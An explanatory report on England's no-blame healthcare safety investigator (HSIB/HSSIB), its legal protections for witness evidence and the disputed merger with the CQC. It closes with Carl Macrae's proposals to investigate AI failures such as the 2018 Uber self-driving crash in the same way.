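# The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch as a model for independent AI incident investigation

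## How England set up an accident investigator for healthcare

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) investigated serious harm to patients in England from April 2017 until October 2023. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) then took over its work, with legal powers that HSIB never had. Both are described as "no-blame" because their investigators explain why harm happened and how to prevent more of it, and leave fault and liability to courts, employers and professional regulators. The investigators publish safety recommendations in their reports, each addressed to a named organisation, but cannot enforce them.

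England modelled the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) on accident investigators in aviation. HSIB interests people who worry about AI incidents (events in which an AI system contributed to harm, or nearly did) because healthcare had few of aviation's advantages. No treaty required anyone to investigate harm to patients, responsibility was spread across hospitals, suppliers and national agencies, and staff expected an inquiry to end in blame. An investigator of AI failures would face much the same problems at the start. Carl Macrae, a safety researcher whose work helped bring about HSIB, has since argued for investigating AI failures in this way.

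### The aviation model

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigates civil aircraft accidents and serious incidents in the UK. It goes back to a branch founded in 1915 within the Royal Flying Corps. According to its *About us* page, it is now an independent unit within the Department for Transport, and its chief inspector reports directly to the Secretary of State. Its six teams combine inspectors who know flying operations, engineering and flight data recorders.

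After a crash, AAIB inspectors have a right of access to the site, the wreckage and the recorders. They can also summon witnesses and require them to answer questions, as the High Court described in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016). They aim to publish a report within 12 months. Nobody has to follow the AAIB's recommendations. Julian Firth, a principal inspector, told the High Court in *Senior Coroner for West Sussex v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2022) that the AAIB relies instead on its reputation for thorough and impartial work, and that it rarely needs to use its power to summon witnesses.

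The basis for this is the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 to the treaty limits the purpose of investigations to preventing accidents. It also requires states to bar any other use of witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless a competent authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the damage to investigations.

Aviation splits safety work between three kinds of organisation. An airline operates the aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates the airline and, as Deka Chambers' *New Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch* (2016) explains, runs the scheme under which aviation staff must report dangerous events. The AAIB, separate from both, investigates accidents. The separation matters because witnesses speak more freely to someone who cannot take away their licence, and because a regulator that investigated accidents would have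 to judge its own rules. Air accident investigations routinely examine the regulator's activity, as well as organisational culture and equipment manufacturers, according to the Health Foundation's *System safety and the Francis Inquiry*.

English healthcare had operators (the hospitals and clinics) and a regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects providers and can sanction them, but it had no permanent investigator.

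### From a journal article to a statute

In October 2014, Macrae and Charles Vincent argued for a healthcare accident investigator in "Learning from failure", published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. At the time, hospitals investigated their own failures, and public inquiries followed the worst scandals. Macrae said in the journal's press release, which Medical Xpress ran as *Independent safety investigation needed in the NHS* (2014), that none of the existing models had the remit, capacity or authority to drive learning through the whole system.

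A parliamentary inquiry followed within months, with Macrae as a specialist adviser. At its first public session, transcribed in the Public Administration Select Committee's *NHS Complaints and Clinical Failures* (2015), MPs questioned Keith Conradi, then head of the AAIB, and Mike Durkin, NHS England's director of patient safety. Durkin described a national system that received 1.4 million reports a year, of which somewhat under 10,000 concerned death or severe harm. Bernard Jenkin, the committee's chair, brought out in questioning that the system removed names but gave no immunity to the people who reported, whereas evidence given to the AAIB had legal privilege.

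The committee concluded in March 2015 that NHS investigations were "complicated, take far too long and are preoccupied with blame or avoiding financial liability". HSJ's *Morecambe Bay review* reported that Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, backed a unit similar to the AAIB. The government appointed an Expert Advisory Group to design it. Durkin chaired the group, and Conradi and Macrae were members.

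The Department of Health's *Report of the Expert Advisory Group* (2016) is still usable as a specification. The group put independence first and wanted Parliament to guarantee it in primary legislation. It said the new branch should have no part in regulating or commissioning care (a later attempt to merge HSSIB with the CQC conflicted with this) and should be free to investigate the CQC and the Department of Health themselves. The branch alone would choose its cases. The group suggested choosing them by the extent of harm, how often an event recurs, whether the type of failure is new and poorly understood, and whether it points to a problem in many settings. It advised against routine referrals from patients, which would have overwhelmed the branch, and against referrals from ministers, which would have made it look politically controlled.

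Specialists in safety investigation would lead the work and bring in clinical experts as needed. Hospitals would still do the great majority of investigations themselves. Reports would be public, and anyone who received a recommendation would have to publish a reply accepting or disputing it. Patients and families would help set the questions.

The group proposed a compromise on evidence. Families would receive all relevant information about their own relative's care, and investigators would keep everything else they had collected solely for safety purposes unless a court ordered otherwise.

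HSIB opened in April 2017 with Conradi as its chief investigator. Before his appointment, he told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that his only experience of healthcare was the advisory group and his earlier evidence to MPs. His expertise was in professional investigation. HSIB was small, with an initial budget of £3.5 million and a plan for about 30 reviews a year, according to SHP's *Former air crash investigator to head new healthcare safety body*.

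HSIB began without the legislation, as an interim body under NHS Improvement, a regulator. The Royal Society of Medicine's *New NHS safety investigator must become fully independent body* noted this in calling for a statute. The arrangement was awkward because the advisory group had declined to describe an interim model in case anyone thought it acceptable. HSIB had no statutory power to enter a hospital or compel people to answer questions, and no Act of Parliament protected what witnesses told it. It also needed consent from the patient or family before speaking to staff about a case. In *Reviewing our new powers and how they will impact you*, Sean Weaver (2022), then HSIB's deputy medical director, listed this requirement among the things the new law would remove.

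Ministers published a draft bill in 2017 and introduced another in October 2019, according to NHS England's *The legislation*. Parliament passed the measures in the Health and Care Act 2022, and they took effect on 1 October 2023, six and a half years after HSIB opened.

### What the 2022 Act allows and forbids

Part 4 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* gives HSSIB the job of investigating incidents during NHS or private healthcare in England that have or may have implications for patient safety. HSSIB decides which incidents to investigate and must publish its criteria. But the Secretary of State may direct it to investigate a particular incident or type of incident, the ministerial referral that the advisory group had warned against. The minister may also step in if HSSIB is significantly failing in its functions, but may not dictate the outcome of an investigation.

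An investigator who considers it necessary may enter any premises in England except a private home, inspect and copy documents, and take equipment away if removing it puts no patient at risk. The investigator may also send a written notice requiring any person, whether a nurse, a manufacturer or a software supplier, to attend and answer questions or to hand over information, documents or equipment. The person may refuse only if the answer might incriminate them, would endanger a patient, or is covered by legal professional privilege. It is an offence, punishable by a fine, to ignore a notice without reasonable excuse, to obstruct an investigator, or to knowingly give false information.

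In return, HSSIB and everyone who works for it must not disclose "protected material". This means any information, document or object that HSSIB holds for its investigations, that relates to a qualifying incident and is not already lawfully public. According to a University of Birmingham blog, the explanatory notes to the Bill called this the "safe space provision". The Act also overrides officials' powers under other legislation to demand or seize the material, except powers within the competence of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

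The exceptions, most of them in Schedule 14 to the Act, are these:

| Who may receive the material | On what condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague inside HSSIB | Necessary for HSSIB's investigations | The person disclosing it, or an authorised colleague |
| Someone outside HSSIB | Necessary for HSSIB's investigations | Chief Investigator |
| Any person | Necessary to investigate or prosecute an offence against Part 4 itself, such as misleading investigators or leaking | Chief Investigator |
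| A person able to deal with a danger | Serious and continuing risk to a patient or the public, and only as much as that person needs | Chief Investigator |
| Anyone whom a draft report could adversely affect | HSSIB must send them the draft and invite comments; it may send it to others | HSSIB |
| Readers of a published report | Benefit to patient safety outweighs the harm from deterring witnesses and any harm to safety improvement | HSSIB |
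| People covered by ministerial regulations | Regulations may select by kind of material, source or purpose, never by incident | Secretary of State |
| An applicant to the High Court | Interests of justice outweigh the harm from deterring witnesses and any harm to safety improvement | High Court |

Anyone can apply to the High Court for disclosure, and HSSIB may oppose the application. A future minister could also create a new exception by regulation, for example for a professional regulator, without a new Act of Parliament. A witness today has no guarantee that this won't happen.

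No one may use HSSIB's reports in civil or criminal cases about liability, in employment tribunals or in professional disciplinary proceedings, unless the High Court allows it. This is stricter than the rule in aviation, where litigants routinely rely on AAIB reports in civil claims. HSSIB may not name a witness, or anyone involved in the incident, without that person's consent. An organisation that receives a recommendation must reply in writing by a deadline, setting out what it proposes to do. HSSIB can choose whether to publish the reply, although the advisory group wanted publication to be compulsory.

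### A tired surgeon

Suppose a surgeon tells HSSIB's investigators, "I had been on shift too long, I was exhausted, and I cut the wrong duct." The investigators may discuss this with colleagues working on the case. If they need help from a fatigue specialist, the Chief Investigator may approve sharing the surgeon's statement with one. The specialist would commit an offence by knowingly passing it on without reasonable excuse.

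HSSIB is not allowed to pass this information to the surgeon's employer, the General Medical Council (which licenses doctors), the police, the coroner, the patient's family or the family's solicitor. Any of them could apply to the High Court for its disclosure. If HSSIB judges that the benefit outweighs the harm, its published report may explain that fatigue contributed to the injury and recommend changes to rotas, but it may not name the surgeon without consent. The hospital would probably see the passage about fatigue in draft.

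If, however, the surgeon is due back in theatre tomorrow in the same state, that looks like a serious and continuing risk, and the Chief Investigator may tell the hospital's medical director as much as the director needs in order to act. The Act allows this warning but does not require it, whereas the advisory group had said that the branch *must* notify the authorities when it found wrongdoing or negligence that put patients in immediate danger. If the surgeon has since retired, the danger has passed, and HSSIB keeps even a grossly negligent act confidential unless a judge orders disclosure.

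Other bodies can still investigate the surgeon. According to HSSIB's *Sharing information* page, they may interview the same people and obtain the same patient notes and administrative records under their own powers. The General Medical Council can ask the surgeon about that night, and the police can get the rota from the hospital, but neither can get the surgeon's confession from HSSIB.

### The case against secrecy

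A bereaved family may want to hear the confession more than anything else. NHS providers have a duty of candour, an obligation to be open with patients when care goes wrong, which is hard to reconcile with an investigator that knows the truth but is not allowed to tell the family. The advisory group foresaw this problem, so it wanted families to receive everything relevant to their relative's care. The Act has no such exception. HSSIB must publish a process for involving families, so far as is reasonable and practicable, but the bar on disclosure applies to them too.

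The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), who investigates unresolved complaints about the NHS, also objected, writing in *Health and Care Bill* (2022) that no law had restricted the office's access to evidence in this way in its 55 years. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) feared that injured patients would lose access to early accounts by staff and so be unable to tell whether they had a claim. The Act applies to HSSIB and the material it holds, so a hospital's own incident report remains available from the hospital. Patients would lose access to a staff account only where nobody except HSSIB had taken it.

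Coroners came closest to winning an exemption. The government at first planned to give them access to protected material, and MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* recounts how the MDU, a body that defends doctors, campaigned against it. The argument that prevailed was that HSSIB and a coroner would often be examining the same incident, and a coroner who obtained relevant material would in practice have to disclose it at the inquest, so anything said to HSSIB could come out in open court. A peer made this argument in the Lords, in an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Health and Care Bill Debate* (2022). Ministers dropped the plan, and whitford.scot's *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022* (2022) records the MP Philippa Whitford thanking them in the Commons. Coroners can still read the published report, and the Act does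 not exclude it from inquests, as it does from some other proceedings.

The general reply to all these objections is that staff would not give investigators this information if it could be disclosed. Macrae (2018), in *Healthcare safety investigations must offer a safe space for learning*, argued that without protection staff would see investigators as gathering evidence for the prosecution and would respond defensively and legalistically. On this view, the secrecy does not deprive the family of anything, because the surgeon would not have spoken without it.

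That is plausible, but people assert it more confidently than the evidence warrants. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a scholarly critique, argues that a safe space need not lead to learning, and that learning need not lead to safer care. It adds that reviews have found little sign that existing incident reporting systems improve safety. Macrae is also not neutral, since he advised the parliamentary committee, sat on the advisory group and worked at HSIB. To his credit, he still called the approach "relatively new and untested" in healthcare in *Investigating for improvement*, two years after HSIB opened.

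### How the protection fared in court

The best test of such a rule so far comes from aviation. On 22 August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham in Sussex, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived and spoke to the AAIB. Sussex Police, who were running a criminal investigation, asked the High Court for the AAIB's evidence, apparently the first application of its kind in England and Wales. The judges had to weigh the interests of justice against the harm to this and future investigations, much as the 2022 Act now requires for HSSIB.

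The judges treated different kinds of evidence differently. Mr Justice Singh thought disclosure of Hill's statements "almost inconceivable". It would deter future witnesses from speaking candidly, and it would be unfair because the AAIB can compel answers and does not clearly caution people as the police must. The police could also interview Hill themselves, and had done so. The High Court also refused to release reports of test flights and engineering examinations, for reasons it kept confidential.

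The police received the film from inside the cockpit. Cameras had recorded it during the flight, so it did not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Hill had fitted the cameras voluntarily, for leisure and private commercial purposes, and the judge did not believe that releasing the footage would discourage other pilots from doing the same.

Prosecutors then showed the film to the jury at Hill's manslaughter trial in 2019. The BBC and the Press Association asked for the film during the trial, but the judge refused. Hill was acquitted on all counts. The police afterwards returned the footage to the AAIB but kept copies, which the chief constable later admitted was a serious breach of the court's order.

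The coroner then asked for the film and the expert evidence built on it, so that she could examine a theory that the pilot had suffered cognitive impairment. Bereaved families and Hill, whose film it was, supported her. The High Court refused in February 2022. It held that a coroner should not reopen the AAIB's work without credible evidence that it was incomplete, flawed or deficient, and that a paper by a friend of Hill's, a children's cancer specialist, fell far short of that. The judges also accepted that releasing the film could discourage pilots and regulators from putting cameras in cockpits, an argument that had not persuaded the court in 2016.

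The court had more evidence of a chilling effect than the healthcare debate has produced. Firth said he knew of flight crews who had changed how they handled recordings because of earlier disclosures, and of experts who refused to help the AAIB again after an inquest revealed their role. He was an interested party, though the court believed him. In a 2010 case, the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the release of a cockpit voice recording and observed that nobody had offered evidence of any such effect.

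The rulings are only a guide for HSSIB, because they rest on aviation law backed by a treaty. A court would probably treat the surgeon's interview as it did Hill's, although the fairness argument is weaker in healthcare, where a witness may refuse to answer an incriminating question. Recordings are much less protected. International aviation rules protect cockpit recordings whoever holds them, but the 2022 Act protects only what HSSIB holds. If a hospital films an operation, the police can seek the original from the hospital rather than from HSSIB.

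## How investigations are run and what they have changed

HSSIB investigates only a tiny share of the incidents that harm patients. When announcing its annual report, HSSIB (2026) reported 16 new investigations in the year to March 2026. Dash (2026), in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash*, estimated that NHS trusts run up to 3,000 safety investigations a year themselves. Dash chairs NHS England, and the evidence reproduces her review of England's patient safety bodies, which the government published in July 2025.

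### From a concern to a recommendation

In evidence for the Health and Social Care Committee's *The work of NHS England* (2026), Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, said that the CQC tells HSSIB about emerging risks and that members of the public also get in touch. HSSIB then decides for itself what to investigate, using criteria that the 2022 Act requires it to publish, unless the health secretary directs it to take a case.

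Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB looks for safety risks, which occur in well-run organisations as well as bad ones. A hospital's poor performance is therefore not a reason to investigate it. In TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*, an HSSIB witness who had once regulated primary care for the CQC said that a regulator, by contrast, judges one provider against a set of regulations and tells it what to change.

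Investigators spend much of their time inside hospitals and clinics, talking to staff. When HSSIB launches an investigation, other organisations often invite its investigators to look at the same problem there. Staff tell them things they say they would not tell a regulator. Patients also value the confidentiality, because some fear for their continuing treatment if the provider finds out they have talked. Macrae, who appeared beside Benneyworth, added that the protection also helps people inside the CQC and the national bodies point out gaps in how different organisations manage a risk.

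Benneyworth said HSSIB can release protected material where there is criminal liability or a significant regulatory breach, though it sets a very high bar for doing so. The Act's exceptions are narrower, so witnesses who relied on her description would think they were less protected than they are.

Investigators look for whatever made the failure likely, which may have little to do with the person who made the mistake. In one recent investigation, HSSIB examined how well temporary staff could raise concerns and found that significant racism and discrimination hampered them from speaking up. A hospital looking into a single incident might have stopped at the agency nurse who kept quiet. HSSIB made a recommendation to the National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports the people in NHS organisations whom staff can go to with concerns. According to Benneyworth, the office acted on it.

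HSSIB consults on the draft, then addresses its final recommendations only to national organisations and waits for their written replies. These organisations include the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England, the CQC and the Royal Colleges (the professional bodies for each branch of medicine). HSSIB also tries to share what it has learned with local teams.

That choice keeps the number of recommendations down, but nothing changes on a ward until the national body has turned the recommendation into guidance, training or money and hospitals have acted on that. The national body may also be abolished before it acts. The government is abolishing NHS England through a bill now before Parliament, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), so other people will become responsible for whatever NHS England promised to do.

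### The claim of 300 lives a year

HSSIB's favourite example of success concerns aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery. It can kill within hours, and doctors can mistake the pain for something less urgent. Benneyworth told MPs in May 2026 that one recommendation on the condition "has been shown to be saving 300 lives a year".

Two months later, in announcing its annual report, HSSIB made the weaker claim that better diagnosis of aortic dissection was helping more than 300 additional patients a year to get life-saving treatment. Some patients die despite treatment, so the number of lives saved would be smaller. The July announcement also credited better diagnosis in general, whereas Benneyworth had credited a single recommendation. To support her claim, HSSIB would need to show how many of these patients would have been diagnosed anyway as scanning and awareness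 improved. Comparing treatment numbers before and after the recommendation could not separate its effect from those improvements.

The July wording is therefore the one to quote. But even if the recommendation accounts for only a quarter of the extra patients, that is a remarkable result for a small organisation. It came from hospitals changing how they recognise a disease, and nobody was disciplined.

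### Output and uptake

HSSIB has about 50 staff. In the year to March 2026 it published 16 investigation reports, about half the yearly number that HSIB originally planned. They contained 20 safety recommendations. Benneyworth put total recommendations from HSSIB's launch in October 2023 to the end of March 2026 at 37, which leaves about 17 for the first year and a half if both figures count the same things.

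A low count is not a fault in itself, because an investigator that issued hundreds of recommendations would probably see fewer of them carried out. The number of the 37 that recipients accepted and then put into practice matters more. Benneyworth gave MPs examples of this but no total, and mentioned that HSSIB was working on a "recommendations hub". Counting acceptances alone would not show whether anything changed, because an organisation can agree to a recommendation and do nothing. Jeremy Hunt, by then a former health secretary, complained to the committee that governments routinely agree "in principle" with the recommendations of MPs' committees and then ignore them.

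Dash estimated that the safety organisations created in recent years, including HSSIB, together cost at least £60 million a year, and that government-sponsored reviews and inquiries into safety had cost at least £100 million more.

### The maternity programme

From 2018, HSIB also ran a separate programme of investigations into maternity and newborn safety incidents, as part of a national drive to make maternity care safer. The programme was meant to provide independent, standardised and family-focused investigations, according to Social Care Today's *CQC takes over hosting of maternity and newborn safety investigations programme* (2023). HSSIB's national investigations instead start from a risk that many hospitals may share.

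When HSSIB was set up in October 2023, the maternity programme moved to the CQC instead and became Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations (MNSI). The Department of Health and Social Care thought this was the most streamlined arrangement, and the programme expected to benefit from a larger organisation's resources, including better data analysis. The programme's staff and methods stayed the same. MNSI's *Maternity investigations programme to be hosted by Care Quality Commission* said the investigations would remain independent.

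After the split, the 2022 Act's ban on disclosure covered HSSIB investigations but not the maternity programme (MNSI), which moved to the CQC. A midwife who talks to MNSI therefore has less assurance that her account will stay confidential than she would in an HSSIB investigation. The ban also doesn't prevent MNSI from sharing information with a bereaved family.

MNSI is in one sense a precedent for putting investigators inside the regulator. But it is a poor guide to what would happen to HSSIB inside the CQC, because MNSI brought none of the evidence that the Act forbids CQC inspectors to see.

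### Woolly reports and ignored recommendations

Hunt, a friendly critic, called HSSIB's record "mixed" when he gave evidence alongside Benneyworth and Macrae. He thought some of the early reports were "a bit woolly", though he said the confidentiality now worked well. His larger complaint was that HSSIB's recommendations often lead to very little because hospitals are busy. If the AAIB found a faulty screw in a jet engine, he said, airlines would replace it worldwide at once, though an HSSIB recommendation could save as many lives. He admitted to exaggerating a bit.

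The comparison is somewhat unfair to HSSIB. A faulty screw can be identified and replaced, but a staff culture in which agency nurses are afraid to speak up has no such simple fix. Some of what Hunt called woolliness may come from the subjects HSSIB chooses, although that would not excuse a vague recommendation.

Hunt's remedy was a legal duty on the National Quality Board, which brings together the leaders of the main national health bodies. Within six months of any recommendation from a public inquiry, the board would have to decide whether the NHS would carry it out, who would do it and by when. Preferably, the duty would also cover recommendations from a committee of MPs. The duty would go further than the written replies HSSIB already receives, because one body would accept or reject each recommendation and set a date.

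HSSIB has also had internal problems. Benneyworth, its chief executive, told MPs that it had "a lot of cultural issues", which she described as very well documented, and that staff had worked incredibly hard to deal with them. She now considers the team high-performing, but she gave this view while arguing that a move to the CQC could damage the organisation.

The quantity of advice is also a problem. Macrae once counted 126 organisations with some regulatory influence on a healthcare provider, and Dash told the committee that the number was closer to 150 or 160. Her review cited over 1,400 recommendations from 30 inquiries over 30 years, and more than 450 on maternity care alone from the past five years. Most came without any estimate of what they would cost or achieve. Dash reported that staff find them confusing and that hospitals move clinicians out of patient care to check that other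 clinicians are complying.

Benneyworth replied that HSSIB's recommendations were not the problem, as there were only 37 and none went to a hospital. HSSIB had itself raised the problem of too many recommendations in 2024. She is plainly right about the numbers. But to someone on a ward, an HSSIB recommendation is one more piece of national guidance, and they have no reason to care that HSSIB issues unusually few.

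Dash also criticised HSSIB for drifting into more systemic recommendations. She said the government had set it up to look at specific incidents of severe harm, like investigators in other industries. Her example was its report on corridor care, which means treating patients in hospital corridors when no beds are available. She said NHS England's board already knew about this from its own daily data, and several think tanks had covered it. She would rather HSSIB examined why surgeons still leave swabs inside patients.

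She has a point about corridor care, where a national investigator adds little if everyone knows the causes and nobody has the money or authority to remove them. But she is wrong about the history, because the advisory group's criteria for choosing cases already directed HSIB towards systemic problems.

### The attempt to move HSSIB into the regulator

HSSIB had been a statutory body for 21 months when Dash's review appeared. She recommended that it continue as a centre of excellence for investigations but become a "discrete branch" of the CQC. Ministers accepted all nine of her recommendations (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In May 2026 they introduced a Health Bill that would abolish HSSIB and transfer its functions.

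The case for the merger began with the failure Hunt had described. Dash argued that the CQC sees care across the whole system every day, so it could spot a worrying pattern and send in specialist investigators to find the cause. In a fact sheet published with the Bill, the Department of Health and Social Care added that providers would hear safety recommendations more clearly if they came from their regulator. The CQC's regulatory and investigative staff could also learn from each other. Witnesses would keep their legal protection, regulatory staff would be barred from seeing protected material, and the transfer would wait until ministers were satisfied that the CQC had improved.

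Some of the case for the merger is inconsistent with how HSSIB works. The CQC already tells HSSIB about emerging risks. The CQC has authority over providers, but HSSIB makes no recommendations to providers, and it is hard to see why NHS England or a Royal College would respond faster to the CQC. The merger would also do little to reduce the excess of advice. Joe Robertson, an MP on the committee, could not see how it would reduce the clutter if the same investigators kept making the same recommendations. Another MP, speaking in a debate carried by Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, asked why the government would spend the money if investigations were to continue unaffected.

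The main objection was that the regulator might have to act on what staff told investigators in confidence. Hunt asked MPs to imagine a midwife who tells investigators in confidence about something that breached regulations. The CQC could be legally obliged to use information held elsewhere in its organisation, and he thought an informal separation between departments would not be enough to prevent this. One part of the CQC might then have to go to the High Court to get evidence from another part. Even if the law fully protected what the midwife said, she might not trust it, and she would say less if she thought that being honest could lead to her unit being closed.

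The CQC shared this worry. Dash said it had supported the merger during her review, but by May 2026 it was telling MPs that it had not yet found a workable way to resolve the conflict completely, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. It feared that it would hold information about a risk to patients but not be allowed to act on it. The charity Patient Safety Learning reported that the CQC also described a case in which its regulatory side would ask a court to admit an investigation report as evidence while its investigators opposed the request. The CQC's account is the most persuasive evidence in the dispute, because it stood to gain new powers and had little reason to invent such problems.

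Macrae also pointed out that HSSIB investigates the CQC, so after a merger one part of the regulator would be examining another while withholding evidence from it. He could not think of any wording in the Bill that would fix this, because investigating and regulating are fundamentally different jobs. He cited the High Court's refusal to give the police the AAIB's evidence on the Shoreham crash, but did not mention that the police did receive the cockpit film.

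The choice of cases was also disputed. Dash wanted HSSIB to agree the scope of its investigations with the Department of Health and Social Care through the National Quality Board. Macrae objected that the board's members run the bodies that an investigator might need to examine. Benneyworth said she had written to ministers asking that nobody have the power to stop an investigation or forbid a recommendation. Dash replied that the board is a collective with a great deal of data and is well placed to say which problems deserve in-depth investigation. Her proposal may well produce sensible priorities, but it would also let the leaders of the health service steer investigators away from their own decisions.

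Benneyworth was less absolute than Macrae about whether a merger could work. She pointed to Healthwatch England, a patients' organisation within the CQC that has had its own board and identity, and thought that even a separate email address would affect how openly people talked. A single board would put the CQC's directors in the difficult position of being responsible for an organisation holding information they were not allowed to know. To address this, a July 2026 amendment recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* would have placed the investigators under an operationally independent committee, with a chair appointed by the health secretary and a majority of members from outside the CQC.

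The CQC was also struggling. It had no permanent chair or chief executive in May 2026, and Wes Streeting, as health secretary, had called it "failing" and HSSIB "successful", according to HSJ's *Streeting*. He promised "enormous care" in joining the two bodies. Benneyworth had asked several times how ministers would judge whether the CQC was ready, but had received no answer. Hunt thought it would not be ready for several years.

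Opposition to the merger had been growing since before the Bill. Bernard Jenkin, whose committee had first proposed the investigator, called the merger "fundamentally wrong" in HSJ's *Merging watchdog into CQC will ‘destroy’ independence*. Patient Safety Learning's *MPs urge Streeting to stop “forced merger” of agencies* (2026) reported that the all-party parliamentary group on patient safety, which Hunt co-chairs, wrote to Streeting in March. Hunt agreed with Dash that there were too many safety bodies, but he wanted to keep the investigator separate and have somebody track its recommendations.

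Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) announced the reversal on 22 October, a day after HSJ broke the story. The Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet the same day to reflect proposals that keep HSSIB's current status in legislation.

The Bill is not yet law. It reached the House of Lords on 9 September, and peers were still considering amendments in committee in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). Until Parliament settles the final text, HSSIB's reprieve depends on the government's commitment. For now, HSSIB remains separate from the CQC under the 2022 Act.

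## Proposals to investigate AI failures in the same way

Macrae began applying these ideas to AI while HSIB was still an interim body. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasted two ways of responding when an AI system goes wrong. In the film *Blade Runner*, specialist agents hunt down and destroy rogue humanoid machines. "Tin kickers" are air crash investigators, nicknamed for picking through wreckage.

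| | "Blade Runner" governance | "Tin Kicker" governance |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look | One deviant individual or component, to disable and remove | The whole system, from the technology up to the regulator |
| Purpose | Retribution for past behaviour | Learning, without attributing blame or liability |
| What to ask | Whether someone or something breached a standard set in advance | How the work is really done, and why unexpected behaviour made sense in its context |
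| Who takes part | A closed group working in secret | Everyone with a stake, though investigators keep authority over the findings |

Although the film is a caricature, Macrae thought its principles were already in use. Companies and prosecutors had blamed individual operators when complex AI failed, and many AI ethics guidelines treated accountability as deciding, after a failure, who was responsible.

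The last row of the table fits HSSIB only in part, because the ban on disclosure would prevent people from reading a developer's evidence.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator was on board to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2019. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) later reanalysed the crash using 48 public documents, 18 of them from the NTSB.

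The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and at each switch it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. With 1.5 seconds left, it treated her as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds it identified an emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to reduce hard braking at false alarms, and the operator got no warning during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car still did not brake, because Uber relied on the operator to respond to imminent collisions and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

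The in-car camera showed the operator looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a TV show. Prosecutors charged her in 2020. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes her as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

Macrae sorted the sources of risk in such systems into five kinds, all of which an investigator could have looked for in Tempe:

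- Structural risks come from how the technical and human parts of a system depend on each other. When the software failed to classify Herzberg, it could not predict her path, so the car took no early avoiding action, and the delay then used up most of the time left for braking. The only remaining safeguard was one person's constant attention.
- Organisational risks come from how people staff, supervise and manage the work. Uber had no safety management system for its tests. Five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no routine check on whether they were watching the road. Macrae also puts weak regulation here, since Arizona did not monitor the safety of the tests.
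- Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do. Uber's software made no assumption that a pedestrian in the road, away from a crossing, might be trying to get to the other side.
- Epistemic risks come from how people build up knowledge of a system, or remain ignorant of it. Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, so the company could not be sure how a new version would behave.
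- Cultural risks come from shared values, beliefs and habits. Some operators reportedly felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible, and there were reports that Uber did not always act quickly on safety concerns.

The categories overlap a good deal. Macrae himself treats the missing track tests as a structural problem, and the one-second delay appears in his examples of structural, organisational and technological risk. The overlap matters little if investigators use the list to avoid stopping too early, but it would make statistics based on the categories unreliable. Macrae also called the framework provisional because it rested on a single case. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), he later tested it against 40 interviews with people who develop, manage or regulate AI in healthcare, and extended it to cover what makes such systems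 resilient.

Nearly half of the documents in the 2022 study were press reports. Macrae used them because they described Uber's internal culture in detail, and several disclosed emails and presentations. Even the NTSB, an experienced official investigator, had not explored the culture in that detail, and neither had Uber's own safety reviews. Protected disclosure might have brought some of the journalists' inside sources to the investigators instead, though that is a guess.

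### What Macrae wants healthcare to build

In 2026 Macrae returned to healthcare with "What happens when 'AI kills a patient'?", an article in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. Macrae asked how anyone will detect that AI has harmed a patient, how organisations will share the data needed to understand the harm, who will investigate it, and who will be accountable for improvement. In *Systemic AI Safety*, Macrae (2026) turned these questions into an assessment that hospitals and national bodies can work through.

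Suppose an AI tool that reads scans tends to miss tumours in one group of patients. Each hospital using it sees a few missed cancers, which look like errors that radiologists also make, so someone has to monitor the tool's results across many hospitals to notice the pattern. The hospitals know which patients turned out to have cancer, and the supplier knows which version of the software was running, so neither can explain the failure without the other's data. The investigation also needs people who understand both the software and a busy radiology department. Somebody then has to decide whether the supplier changes the tool, the hospitals change how they use it, or both, and check that the changes are made.

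Macrae's proposals are closest to extending existing investigators, and are less specific than a call for an AI version of the AAIB. The 2021 essay offers general principles and points out that the NTSB was already applying them to self-driving cars. The 2026 assessment says that healthcare can build on its existing infrastructure, with new arrangements for working across organisations, and the journal article names HSSIB as a body to build on. Neither the essay nor the assessment designs a new national body for AI, and the assessment raises but does not answer the question of where expert investigation teams should be based. Anyone proposing an investigator with powers over AI developers can cite Macrae for the method, but has to argue for the institution separately.

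### A flight recorder for robots

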